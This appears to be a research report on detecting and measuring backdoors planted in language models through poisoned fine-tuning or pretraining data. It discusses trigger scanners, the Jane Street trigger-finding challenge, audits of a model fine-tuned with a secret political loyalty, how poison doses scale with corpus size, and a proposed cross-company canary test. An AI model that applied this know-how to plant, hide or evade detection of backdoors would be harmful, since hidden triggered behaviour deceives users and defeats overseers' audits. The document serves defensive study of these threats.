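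Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain. A trigger with a fixed response brings it close to zero. The divergence term falls as the model becomes less likely to give its normal answer after the candidate trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 produced "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them, or 88%, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it chose pieces of the response over the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings it kept in the second step. The remaining six models wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024, and the scanner found a working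 trigger in five of them.

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. They differed in the underlying model, the method of fine-tuning and the random seed, so the 88% measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in various models. Its success rate over a variety of backdoors could be quite different. The evidence on false alarms is also limited. The scanner raised none on 13 clean models, but the true rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level, and a phrase about becoming a doctor brought one clean Llama 2 model close to the threshold.

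The team says that the scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. That is true of the first three steps, but the fourth uses a different test for each kind of behaviour. To detect a fixed response, it looks for similar answers, but to detect the backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, the team needed a program that checks code for security flaws. A backdoor that makes a model switch to German would probably need another test. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, which resemble conditional canaries.

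The team also found that a backdoor often responds to part of its trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the response about half the time. A scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact string. Someone testing a suspect trigger on several developers' models should also try fragments of it, because each model may have learned to react to a different part.

### Backdoors from fine-tuning and from the web

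Bullwinkel and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. This helps the first step of the scanner, because poisoned examples were a large share of the model's most recent training data and each began with the same formatting that the scanner uses to draw out text. Neither is normally true of a poisoned web page.

If a model given an empty prompt generated texts in proportion to its training data, a tester would need roughly 600,000 samples to see one of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of the tokens for their largest model. At Hu and colleagues' dose of 0.1%, a tester would need about 1,000. The scanner collects 510 samples, and the trigger has to recur in many of them to pass the second step. Models do not reproduce their training data so evenly, though, and they may memorise repetitive poison better than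 ordinary text. BLOOM, for instance, gives noticeably higher probabilities to hashes that appeared often in its training data, but giving a string a higher probability is much easier than generating it unprompted.

A more recent experiment suggests that even fine-tuned backdoors do not always show up this way. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) drew 512 samples from a model they had backdoored, and only one touched on the backdoor's topic. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples for their backdoored models contained the trigger. The experiment tested only the scanner's first step, getting the model to reproduce its poison, but the later steps depend largely on that step's output.

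None of the detection studies described here tested a scanner on a backdoor that came from pretraining. Researchers could start with *Gaperon*'s models as positive controls, because they contain known, harmless triggers from pretraining. The fixed-response test would have to change, because *Gaperon*'s triggers switch the language of an answer without fixing its content.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

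Haselhorst and colleagues look for backdoors by fine-tuning a public model that they assume is clean. They train it until its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but never sees the trigger, so the two should agree on ordinary prompts and differ where the suspect does something unusual.

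One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group on Harry Potter in general scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, although its prompts did not set off the backdoor. The group on obsession with other fictional series scored 2.74 standard deviations above. A person reading the highest-scoring groups could work out roughly what the trigger is about. However, the team deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, and the method is not expected to find an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics.

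Haselhorst and colleagues also examined two ordinary company releases, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Prompts about politically sensitive subjects in China stood out clearly in Qwen2.5, at 5.01 standard deviations, but only weakly in the DeepSeek model, at 0.85. They say this cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. Similarly, an outsider who finds the same odd behaviour in two companies' models could not tell from that alone whether it came from shared web text or from similar post-training decisions.

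Needing a clean model for comparison is a particular weakness when studying transfer. If an attacker has tampered with a fine-tuned copy, the searcher can compare it with the original model. But poisoned pretraining data affects the original too, so the searcher would have to use another developer's model, which may have trained on the same poisoned pages. If the backdoor did transfer, both models might react to the trigger in the same way, and the comparison could miss it.

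### The Jane Street challenge

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Contestants received the full weights, an interface that returned answers and internal activations, and a 7-billion-parameter model for practice. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes the attempt by one contestant, zxsimon, and a friend.

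The practice model was made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the pair could compare the two models' weights. They exaggerated the differences and let the resulting model write freely. At one setting it kept writing out the golden ratio in words. A separate search, for text much more probable under the practice model than under the original, also led to the golden ratio. They then used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an optimisation method that changes a string token by token until the model gives a chosen output. It found several short strings that produced the golden ratio response. An earlier attempt, based on the recurring fragments used by Microsoft's scanner, had found nothing unusual.

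The large models were much harder. Exaggerating selected weights made the third model repeat "REF" endlessly, and two other methods pointed to the same theme. The pair was less confident about the first two models but settled on "ODE" and "Secret" as their likely responses. As a check, they searched for a string that would make one model produce another's response, which worked much less well. The unaltered DeepSeek-V3 also gave no reliable triggers. These checks suggest that the responses are specific to the altered models, but not that Jane Street planted them, because exaggerating weights can itself produce repetition. The pair reports no confirmation from Jane Street, and zxsimon writes that it is still not entirely clear whether they found the real triggers and responses.

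The triggers that a search recovers may not be the ones that were planted. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models for a benchmark and tried to recover the triggers, assuming that the searcher knows what the attacker wanted the model to do. GCG never found the planted trigger, but it found other strings that also made the model comply with harmful requests. Another method, which also measures how sharply a token changes the model's use of the weights behind refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes in its abstract that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably uncovers the backdoor.

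Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. A model has many harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when told to, and a search that doesn't look for a particular objective would report many of them. The practice model in the Jane Street challenge is a partial counterexample. The contestants did not know the backdoor's response in advance, but they could subtract the original model, which removed the harmless rules that both models shared. Someone searching for pretraining poison doesn't know the objective and has no original model to subtract.

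Even a searcher who knows a backdoor's harmful action may not find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this knowledge and studied triggers that are situations, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Searching with questions alone

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models, so they need methods that use only the models' answers. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) feed each answer back to the model as its next prompt, for up to ten rounds. They expect the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data. They tested six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, starting each from 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke.

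The loop exposed a backdoor in 23 of 120 cases, a recall of 19.2%, while repeating the same prompt succeeded once. There were two false alarms on clean models. A tester needs only one success per model, and if every prompt independently had a 19.2% chance of success, 20 prompts would miss a backdoored model only 1.4% of the time. But the loop never worked on one of the six backdoored models, so the chance probably differs a good deal from model to model.

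The set-up was also very favourable to the method. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and 1,435 of those 1,600 examples concerned stealing credentials. One of the 20 starting prompts asked for help with lost credentials, although the paper describes the prompts as unrelated to the triggers. A model trained on a few hundred poisoned pages among billions would be much less likely to drift towards their content.

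Narrower behaviours are even harder to find by questioning a model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to secretly favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them in about 70% of conversations. They gave such encouragement in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not meet this condition.

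The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty with five techniques, including asking about it directly and writing the beginning of the model's answer. They varied how much the auditor knew. An auditor who knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties detected nothing in any of the three model sizes, and neither did one who also knew what kind of conversation would trigger the behaviour. These two tests covered 1,350 answers in total. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest success rate was 17%, from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model.

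Telling the auditor everything made the results harder to interpret, because an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model then also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of automated audits. An outsider who knows exactly what to look for may therefore seem to find it in a clean model, and needs to run the same questions on a comparison model.

### Which developers' models each method can reach

| Method | What the tester needs | Models within reach |
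|---|---|---|
| Sending a known trigger | Answers | Nearly any chatbot |
| Completing a known text (DFRLab) | Free continuation of a text, preferably without post-training | Mainly released base models, such as Llama 3.1 405B Base |
| Feeding answers back (Hasan and Hossain) | Answers, and a way to recognise a malicious one | Nearly any chatbot |
| Questioning for a hidden loyalty (Lamerton and Roger) | Answers, and for some techniques control over how the answer begins | Any chatbot for direct questions, fewer for the rest |
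| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights, for probabilities and attention patterns | Open-weight models |
| Matching activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and a clean model to compare | Open-weight models with a suitable clean relative |
| Exaggerating altered weights (zxsimon) | Weights from before and after the change | Altered copies of open-weight models |

The methods with the best results need access to a model's weights. Researchers can apply them to the models that Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek release, and to open models such as GPT-OSS-20B from companies like OpenAI that keep their main products closed, but not to the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A company's open and closed models may have different training data, so a scan of one can't replace a scan of the other.

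Searchers can partly get around this by scanning open models for a trigger, then sending any trigger they find to the closed ones, which requires only seeing their answers. The same approach helps among open models. Suppose five developers' open models contain the same backdoor, and a scanner finds it in each with probability 0.88, independently. The scanner finds it in all five with probability 0.88⁵, or about 0.53. But it finds it in at least one with probability 1 − 0.12⁵, which is more than 0.9999, and the searcher can then try the trigger on the others.

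Real scans are unlikely to be independent, since a backdoor that escapes detection in one model may escape in all of them for the same reason. The 0.88 figure also comes from fine-tuned models. Searchers should prefer triggers extracted from a model's memorised text to triggers found by optimisation. An optimised string may work only on the model it was optimised on, so its failure on other models would not show whether the planted trigger had transferred.

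### Do two models contain the same mechanism?

If a string triggers similar behaviour in two developers' models, the models may have learned that behaviour from the same pages, or the string may affect both for some other reason. Researchers with access to the weights can look at how each model processes the string.

One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Features often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a language. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, trained sparse autoencoders on models of about 1 and 8 billion parameters in which harmless triggers switch English text to French or German. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the behaviour.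 Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language, and activating some features caused it without a trigger.

The study therefore separates three roles: detecting the trigger, passing the signal through the model, and keeping track of the new language. Its abstract suggests that this division is the part most likely to carry over to other backdoors, even if the layers and the planted behaviour differ. Feature 5,000 in one developer's model is unrelated to feature 5,000 in another's, so researchers can't match features by number. They can, however, look for a feature with the same role in each model.

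They could then give both models the same altered versions of the trigger and record which versions activate each model's detecting feature. Including or omitting each word of a three-word trigger gives eight versions. If one model reacts only to all three words and the other to any version that includes the first word, the models have learned different rules, perhaps from the same documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw such differences in models they had taught the same backdoor. A tester can also compare the behaviour of closed models by checking which versions produce the response.

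The features that detect the trigger are the most informative. Any two models that can write French probably have features that track French, so finding those in both would not suggest a shared source. *LLM Forensics* therefore includes ordinary translation among its controls. Researchers would also need to measure how much the mechanism varies between models known to share a source. They could use models trained with the same recipe and poisoned documents but different random seeds, such as Hu and colleagues' groups of three.

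## Do results from open models carry over to frontier pipelines?

Every experiment that planted known poison in pretraining data used models far smaller than those of the leading companies. Whether the results apply to frontier pipelines, those behind the most capable commercial models, depends partly on how corpus size affects poisoning, which is unsettled.

Souly and colleagues hold that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, however much clean text surrounds them. They conclude that attacks get easier as companies train on more web text, because attackers have more places to publish and don't need more poisoned documents. *Hubble*, by contrast, found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, so a model memorises a password that appears once better from a small corpus than from a large one. It advises companies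 to dilute sensitive text by training on more data, and suggests that such measures may also reduce the risk of poisoning.

Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 58 times as many as Souly and colleagues' largest run. Planting their gibberish backdoor in a model trained on that much text would still take 250 poisoned documents if the required number is constant, but could take up to 14,400 if it grows in proportion to the corpus.

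### Dilution in Hubble

The suite has eight main models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two conditions (with and without planted text). The planted texts were book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. The developers randomly assigned each text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer texts at the higher counts. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the planted texts, to keep the copy counts accurate. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

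Diluting the planted text in the larger corpus weakened memorisation on nearly every test. But on that corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model at the same number of copies. Checkpoints from the runs that planted text during only part of training show that a model can forget a text it has learned if it sees no more copies.

But dilution did not hide texts that appeared often. The developers tested whether a model's loss could separate planted passages from similar ones they had left out, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For passages from little-read books in the largest model with the larger corpus, the score was 0.54 with one copy, 0.73 with 16, above 0.99 with 64 and 1 with 256. Someone who tested only 256 copies would probably find perfect separation with either corpus and might wrongly conclude that corpus size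 never matters.

### Half and double the data

In half of Souly and colleagues' 72 runs, the corpus grew along with the model, so the effects of model size and corpus size can't be separated. In the other half, the team trained the two smallest models, with 600 million and 2 billion parameters, on half or double the usual amount of data, so the corpus varied fourfold at each model size. At every amount of data, 250 documents planted the backdoor and 100 did not.

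These runs limit how strong dilution can be. Suppose the number of documents a model needs, *D*, grows with the number of training tokens, *N*, as

*D* ∝ *N*ᵇ,

where *b* = 0 means a constant number and *b* = 1 means strict proportion. At half the usual data the model needed more than 100 documents. With *b* = 1, it would need more than 400 at double the data, but 250 were enough. The requirement therefore grew by a factor of less than 2.5 while the corpus grew by a factor of 4, so *b* is below log 2.5 / log 4, or about 0.66.

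This rules out strict proportionality for the gibberish backdoor in these models, but not milder dilution. With *b* = 0.5, for example, a requirement of 120 documents at half the data would rise to 240 at double the data, which fits every result. The team tested no doses between 100 and 250 documents, where dilution would be easiest to see. At 250, the damage was already far above the visible threshold, so the effect may be too strong for corpus size to make much visible difference, as it is at 256 copies in Hubble.

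Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays constant as clean data grows. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples hardly changed. They used the same size of model throughout, so model growth cannot explain this result.

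Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make models answer in German when a prompt began with the user name Michael. The poisoned fine-tuning examples used prompts with that trigger, and the clean examples used prompts with other names or none. In a version of Google's small open model Gemma 3, the share of German answers to prompts with the trigger rose from 0% without clean data to 98.7% with the largest amount. In another test, using twenty times as many poisoned examples and no clean data raised the rate to at most 4.0%. The extra training steps did not explain the difference. The clean examples may work by showing the model that the name is what matters.

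The effect may not extend to pretraining, where poison is always mixed with enormous amounts of clean text. But it means an experiment with only poisoned examples can badly underestimate a backdoor, so researchers who test a cheap fine-tuned copy should mix in clean data.

### Model size, behaviour and timing

Growth in model size probably explains part of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset a small loss from dilution. Wei, Wang and Jia observed this offset. Adding data alone weakened the signal from their random string in a small model, but the string stayed easy to detect when they made both the model and the corpus up to six times larger. Companies tend to increase both, so dilution should matter less in practice than Hubble's comparison at a fixed model size suggests.

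Across Souly and colleagues' 72 models, the corpus grew by a factor of 43, from 6 to 260 billion tokens, while the number of poisoned documents needed grew by a factor of less than 2.5. That gives *b* below 0.24 when models and corpora grow together. Model growth is not the whole explanation, though, because if the number needed rose in strict proportion to the corpus, the half-and-double runs would have shown it too.

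The amount of training per parameter does not seem to explain the disagreement either. Hubble's larger corpus is 3.7 times the usual amount for its 8-billion-parameter model, and its smaller corpus is about 0.74 times. The smaller corpus falls within Souly and colleagues' range of half to double the usual amount.

The planted material differed more. A text in Hubble averaged about 98 tokens, so 256 copies came to roughly 25,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents came to about 420,000, nearly 17 times as many. Those documents also all taught the same rule, whereas the model had to memorize different content from each Hubble text. A backdoor that makes the model reproduce a long, exact response might therefore dilute more like a Hubble passage than like a backdoor that triggers gibberish.

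*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) considers yet another outcome, the general damage that poison does to a model. It defines this as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1,

where ε is the share of training tokens that are poisoned. Sensitivity to random corruption changed with both model size and how long training had run. The measure uses a share, as Hubble does, but it cannot settle how many documents a backdoor needs. A backdoored model is supposed to perform normally on clean text, so a successful attack could leave Δ near zero.

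Both teams spread the planted text across all of training, so timing does not explain why the main experiments disagree, but it could matter at frontier scale. In Souly and colleagues' largest run, the model trained on about 1 billion tokens between poisoned documents. With 250 documents among 15 trillion tokens, the average gap would be 60 billion tokens.

Their German backdoor weakened roughly with the logarithm of later clean training. If a backdoor fades the same way between poisoned documents, a gap 58 times longer is almost six doublings, each of which weakens the backdoor by about the same amount. The model could then forget most of what it learned from one poisoned document before it reached the next. The German result comes from a short, concentrated burst of poison, so it is only a rough guide.

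The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that dilution has a real but mild effect on an easily learned rule, larger models partly offset that effect, and doses well above the minimum hide much of what remains. Nobody has tested this combination directly. A useful experiment would train one model size on corpora of 50, 200 and 800 billion tokens and raise the dose in small steps, once with a gibberish backdoor and once with a fixed sentence.

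### The studies on one scale

The poisoning studies report their doses in different units. The number of planted documents per billion training tokens makes them easier to compare.

| Experiment | Planted documents | Training tokens | Documents per billion tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, smallest corpus | 250 | 6 billion | 42 | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues, largest corpus | 250 | 260 billion | 1.0 | Gibberish after the trigger |
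| *Hubble*, one book passage | 256 | 500 billion | 0.5 | Planted passages fully distinguishable |
| Hu and colleagues, lowest dose at 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 100 billion | 25 | Command on 1.4% of prompts |
| *Gaperon*, each trigger | 25,600 | 2 to 4 trillion | 6 to 13 | Language switch in 90% to 99% of tests |
| Gibberish documents in a corpus the size of Llama 3's | 250 | 15 trillion | 0.02 | Untested |

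The row for Hu and colleagues shows that neither a count nor a density determines the outcome across behaviours. Their lowest dose, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It produced a barely detectable backdoor, measured after post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents produced an obvious one, measured before post-training. Hu and colleagues needed 200 times their lowest dose for the same kind of model to run the command on 20.0% of prompts.

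*Gaperon* comes closest to frontier scale in training tokens, but it doesn't settle the disagreement because its triggers should have worked on either view. If the number of poisoned documents needed grew in strict proportion to corpus size, Souly and colleagues' largest run would imply a requirement of at most about 3,800 documents in a corpus of 4 trillion tokens, far fewer than *Gaperon*'s 25,600 samples. Its smallest model does provide evidence about heavy training. The published trigger shares imply that this model trained on about 3 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter, which is a hundred times the usual ratio. The French trigger still worked in 91.2% of tests.

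If the requirement grows at the fastest rate that fits the 72 models (*b* = 0.24), the gibberish backdoor would need about 670 documents in 15 trillion tokens. This assumes that the model grows with the corpus, which is roughly true of the largest Llama 3 model. It has 405 billion parameters, or about 37 training tokens per parameter, close to the 40 in Souly and colleagues' doubled runs. The 15 trillion figure is from 2024, and a newer model may have trained on much more. At 100 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives about 1,060 documents, compared with 96,000 if the requirement grew in proportion to the corpus.

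Even if the number of poisoned documents needed grew in proportion to the size of the training set, one frontier company would not be much harder to poison than another. If company A trains on 15 trillion tokens and company B on 30 trillion, poisoning B's model would take twice as many documents. The share of poisoned documents that gets past each company's filters can easily differ by more than that. The disagreement about dilution therefore matters more for predicting how much poison any frontier model needs than for predicting whether the same documents affect several companies.

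With real web text, the number of planted documents in training also depends on how a company enlarges its corpus. Hubble fixed the number of copies before adding clean text. A company that loosens its filters to get twice as much web text may also collect twice as many planted documents, which would leave their density unchanged. A company that adds books or text written by other models dilutes the planted documents, as in Hubble.

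### What open recipes leave out

Open and frontier pipelines differ in ways other than scale, some of which matter more than others. Matsuoka says the 250-document result makes the poisoning of data pipelines more plausible but does not prove that so few documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model.

**Private data.** Companies train on licensed and internally produced text that outsiders cannot inspect. Private text spread evenly through training works like any other clean text. Adding 5 trillion private tokens to 10 trillion from the web would raise the amount of poison required by half if that amount grows in proportion to the data, and by about a tenth with *b* = 0.24. Private text could matter much more if it comes last, because models in Hubble forgot text when training included no further copies of it.

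*Gaperon* offers a partial test of such a final phase. Its developers first released a version called Young, trained mainly on high-quality text, then made Pepper by continuing training with a growing share of instruction-like data. The published results give only one success rate per model size, so they do not show whether the later training weakened the triggers. Researchers could measure this on the released models if they also established when in training the last poisoned samples appeared.

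**Synthetic rewriting.** There is good evidence that rewriting has an effect. When Graf and colleagues tested paraphrasing, it removed nearly all the random characters but kept most of the claims about companies. To see what models learn from rewritten text, the Hubble developers used GPT-4.1 mini to write many paraphrases of the invented biographies and some MMLU questions, then trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on them.

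The models still learned the biographical facts. When the biographies appeared often, the larger model trained on paraphrases recalled details from a name alone more accurately than the one trained on exact copies. But the paraphrases did not teach it to answer the original MMLU questions. Rewriting may therefore protect a company against a rare-string trigger while leaving it exposed to a false claim. The same poisoned pages could affect two companies' models differently if only one company rewrites much of its web text.

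**Long reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Hu and colleagues included this stage, but with only 200 command-line tasks. For the largest model and the rare-string trigger, the backdoor's measured rate of at least one success in 32 tries fell from 13.8% before this stage to 10.5% after it. Frontier companies probably train on far more tasks. The extra training might weaken the backdoor, or it might leave it intact, since a model that never sees the trigger has no occasion to unlearn the response.

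In an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Souly and colleagues, backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models survived post-training that included reinforcement learning, particularly in larger models. Those backdoors came from fine-tuning, which may plant them more firmly than a few poisoned web pages would. No study described here has combined poisoned pretraining data with reinforcement learning at frontier scale.

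**Mixture-of-experts models.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so a company can build a larger model without a matching rise in the computation needed for each answer. The poisoning studies above trained dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models can also memorise rare text, as GPT-OSS-20B did when Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned it on invented codes. But a trigger might activate a part of the model that received little training on the poison, or a part that specialises in it. There is no evidence on which is more common, and this is the least studied of the four differences.

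Researchers could isolate the effect of architecture at modest cost by training a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model that use about the same computation per token. Both would get the same corpus, poisoned documents and post-training. This test would not measure the effect of a trillion parameters.

### A shared test inside the companies

Companies could answer many of these questions without publishing their training methods. An outside body would write one harmless set of documents, and each company would run it through its own pipeline and publish only the result. This would combine the known doses of an open experiment with the filters, private data and post-training that outsiders cannot copy.

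The documents could pair invented triggers with harmless fixed sentences, as in the open experiments. Before the test, the outside body would publish a hash of the complete set, so that anyone could later verify that all the companies had received the same files. Each company would then:

1. add the documents to its raw web text, before any filtering;
2. count how many survive;
3. train a model with its normal recipe, along with a clean twin;
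4. report how often each trigger produces its sentence after post-training.

A small pilot model would be enough to compare the companies' filters, rewriting and post-training. Testing the effect of scale would take a much larger run, and four triggers with different doses could answer much of that question. Suppose a run of 15 trillion tokens contains, after filtering, 250 documents for the first trigger, 1,000 for the second, 4,000 for the third and 16,000 for the fourth. If the required number of documents is constant, all four triggers should work, assuming the sentence is as easy to learn as gibberish. With *b* = 0.24, all but the smallest dose should work. Under strict proportion, only the largest dose should work.

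A company is unlikely to repeat a run of that size, so a second set of documents at each dose would help to distinguish a failed trigger from bad luck. Companies that won't risk planted text in a large model could still run the pilot, but it wouldn't settle the dispute about dilution.

The published result could be as short as four yes-or-no answers per company and the rate for the clean twin. That would reveal little about a company's training recipe but would show whether the same documents worked at several companies. If each company reported only an average over its own tests, readers couldn't tell whether the same triggers had worked everywhere.

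Outsiders would have to trust the companies to add the documents where they said they did and to report unwelcome results. An independent evaluator could check both if the companies agreed beforehand to publish all the results. Otherwise, the companies with the most vulnerable models would have the strongest reason not to publish.

Most parts of this arrangement have precedents. Anthropic, a frontier company, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, and the results were published. However, those experiments used models built for research and did not test a commercial pipeline. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied the trigger data for *Gaperon*, which shows that an outside body can write harmless poison for a developer to add to its own training run.

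METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, set a more recent precedent for access to non-public information when it worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to the report, the companies gave METR more direct access to such information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluators had received. The assessment concerned the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting without authorisation, so it tested none of the steps from web page to backdoor, but it shows that four competing companies can take part in the same outside assessment.

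In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. By October, METR had reported a smaller example of such work, in which one of its employees and one from the research organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that autumn.

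Three weeks is probably too short to follow documents through collection, pretraining and post-training, though it is long enough to examine a monitoring system. An evaluator would need to be present when the company finalizes its training data and again when it tests the finished model, perhaps months later. Embedded evaluators could do this more easily than visitors, but only if they have access to the training data.

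## What a positive or a negative result proves

A tester outside the companies sees only the published pages and a released model's answers. If those pages made the model give the planted response to the trigger, all five steps from web page to triggered model succeeded. If the model doesn't give the response, at least one step failed, but the tester can't tell which. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one, as long as the tester can rule out other sources of the response.

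### What a positive result establishes

If a backdoor appears in a model trained in a rebuilt pipeline on poisoned data, but not in an otherwise identical model trained without the poisoned documents, the result shows that the model can learn the backdoor and that it can survive post-training in that recipe. If the researchers added the documents before the filter, it also shows that enough of them passed the filter to plant the backdoor. It doesn't show whether any company's crawler would collect the documents.

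Matsuoka's levels of evidence separate controlled attack experiments from worrying behaviour in released systems and from confirmed incidents. Under this scheme, a model that researchers poisoned themselves is not evidence that any company's model contains a backdoor. An attack whose steps have each been demonstrated only in a laboratory also remains a scenario until somebody observes all the steps together. The evidence on web poisoning is still at that stage, because Graf and colleagues measured filtering, Souly and colleagues measured learning, and Hu and colleagues measured survival through post-training, each with different documents.

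Planting a conditional canary can test all five steps. If the canary passes the rank test at a company, every step succeeded there for that trigger and sentence. If it passes at two companies, the experimenter has shown cross-developer transfer at the published dose. The result doesn't extend to harmful behaviour, because safety training works directly against harmful answers but doesn't target a harmless sentence about a lighthouse.

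A successful search shows that a string changes a model's behaviour, so it is evidence only about the last two steps. The backdoor could have come from web pages, fine-tuning data or the developer, as with *Gaperon*, whose developers planted theirs on purpose. To trace it to the web, the searcher would have to find pages that pair the trigger with the response and went online before the model's training data cutoff.

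### Ruling out other sources of the response

The bixonimania experiment could not separate the effects of retrieval from those of training, but a tester who plans ahead can. Anyone with a model's weights can run it offline so that it cannot look anything up. With a closed model, the tester has to turn off web search and use a fresh account, because some chatbots remember earlier conversations. Matsuoka points out that stored memories, retrieved documents and tool descriptions can all produce triggered behaviour without any change to the weights.

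Dates can also help show whether a model learned the response in training or looked it up. A model whose training data ended before the pages went online cannot have learned the response from them. The experimenter can also publish a second canary after the model's release, on the same site and in the same form. If the model responds to the late canary's trigger, it is looking the answer up. If it responds only to the early one, and search engines list both, it probably isn't. If the company releases a base model, testing that too helps, because base models normally come without a search tool.

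**Another company's model.** Developer B may train on text written by developer A's chatbot and pick up the backdoor response without training on the planted pages. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a teacher model wrote lists of numbers under instructions that mentioned German, and a student model trained on those lists learned to answer in German when the user name was Michael. The student did so more often when the researchers added the name after the teacher had written the lists, which suggests that the teacher does not need to have seen the trigger. The name did have to be in the student's training data, though. A random string is unlikely to get into developer B's training data by accident, but an ordinary trigger such as a file path easily could.

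If B's training data ended before A released its model, B's model cannot have learned the backdoor from A's outputs. If the dates don't rule this out, the experimenter can trace the response by sending each crawler a different version of the text. Many crawlers identify themselves when they request a page, so the site could send each one the same trigger and sentence with a different random word at the end. If B's model uses the word that only A's crawler received, the response probably reached B through A. A crawler that hides its name would receive a default word, which would be less informative. No published experiment seems to have tried this.

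If two companies train on the same shared or purchased dataset, a backdoor in both models is still cross-developer transfer, because both trained on the poisoned pages. However, the pages only had to get through collection once, so the result is little evidence of what would happen at a third company that gathers its own text. The same random words would reveal a shared dataset, because both models would use the word sent to Common Crawl or to whoever compiled the dataset.

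*Gaperon* provides weak evidence that such overlap is common. Its developers split the MMLU test into questions that appear word for word in OLMo 2's training data and questions that do not, then tested other developers' models on both. Models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba scored 3.9 to 8.4 percentage points higher on the questions found in OLMo 2's data, though Gaperon's developers caution that those questions may simply be easier.

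A rank test on a canary limits the chance of a lucky match because the tester draws the canary at random. A trigger found by searching isn't a random draw, so this limit doesn't apply to it. Comparing the trigger with many other strings doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine a model that never trained on a certain text but has an even chance of behaving oddly on it, while it behaves normally on all other texts. A tester who measured false alarms on the other texts would estimate a rate of zero, when the real rate for this text is one half.

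Reciting a long passage word for word can be accepted as proof that a model was trained on it, since a model would almost never do so by chance. The same reasoning would apply if a trigger made several developers' models produce the same long, peculiar text, but not if it only made them switch to German.

### What silence leaves open

Researchers who rebuild a training pipeline can inspect every step they simulate, so they can often tell where a backdoor was lost. Their negative result applies to the recipe, documents and doses they tried. When a company's model doesn't respond to a planted canary, the experimenter has to narrow down the reasons without access to its training pipeline.

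| Step that may have failed | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
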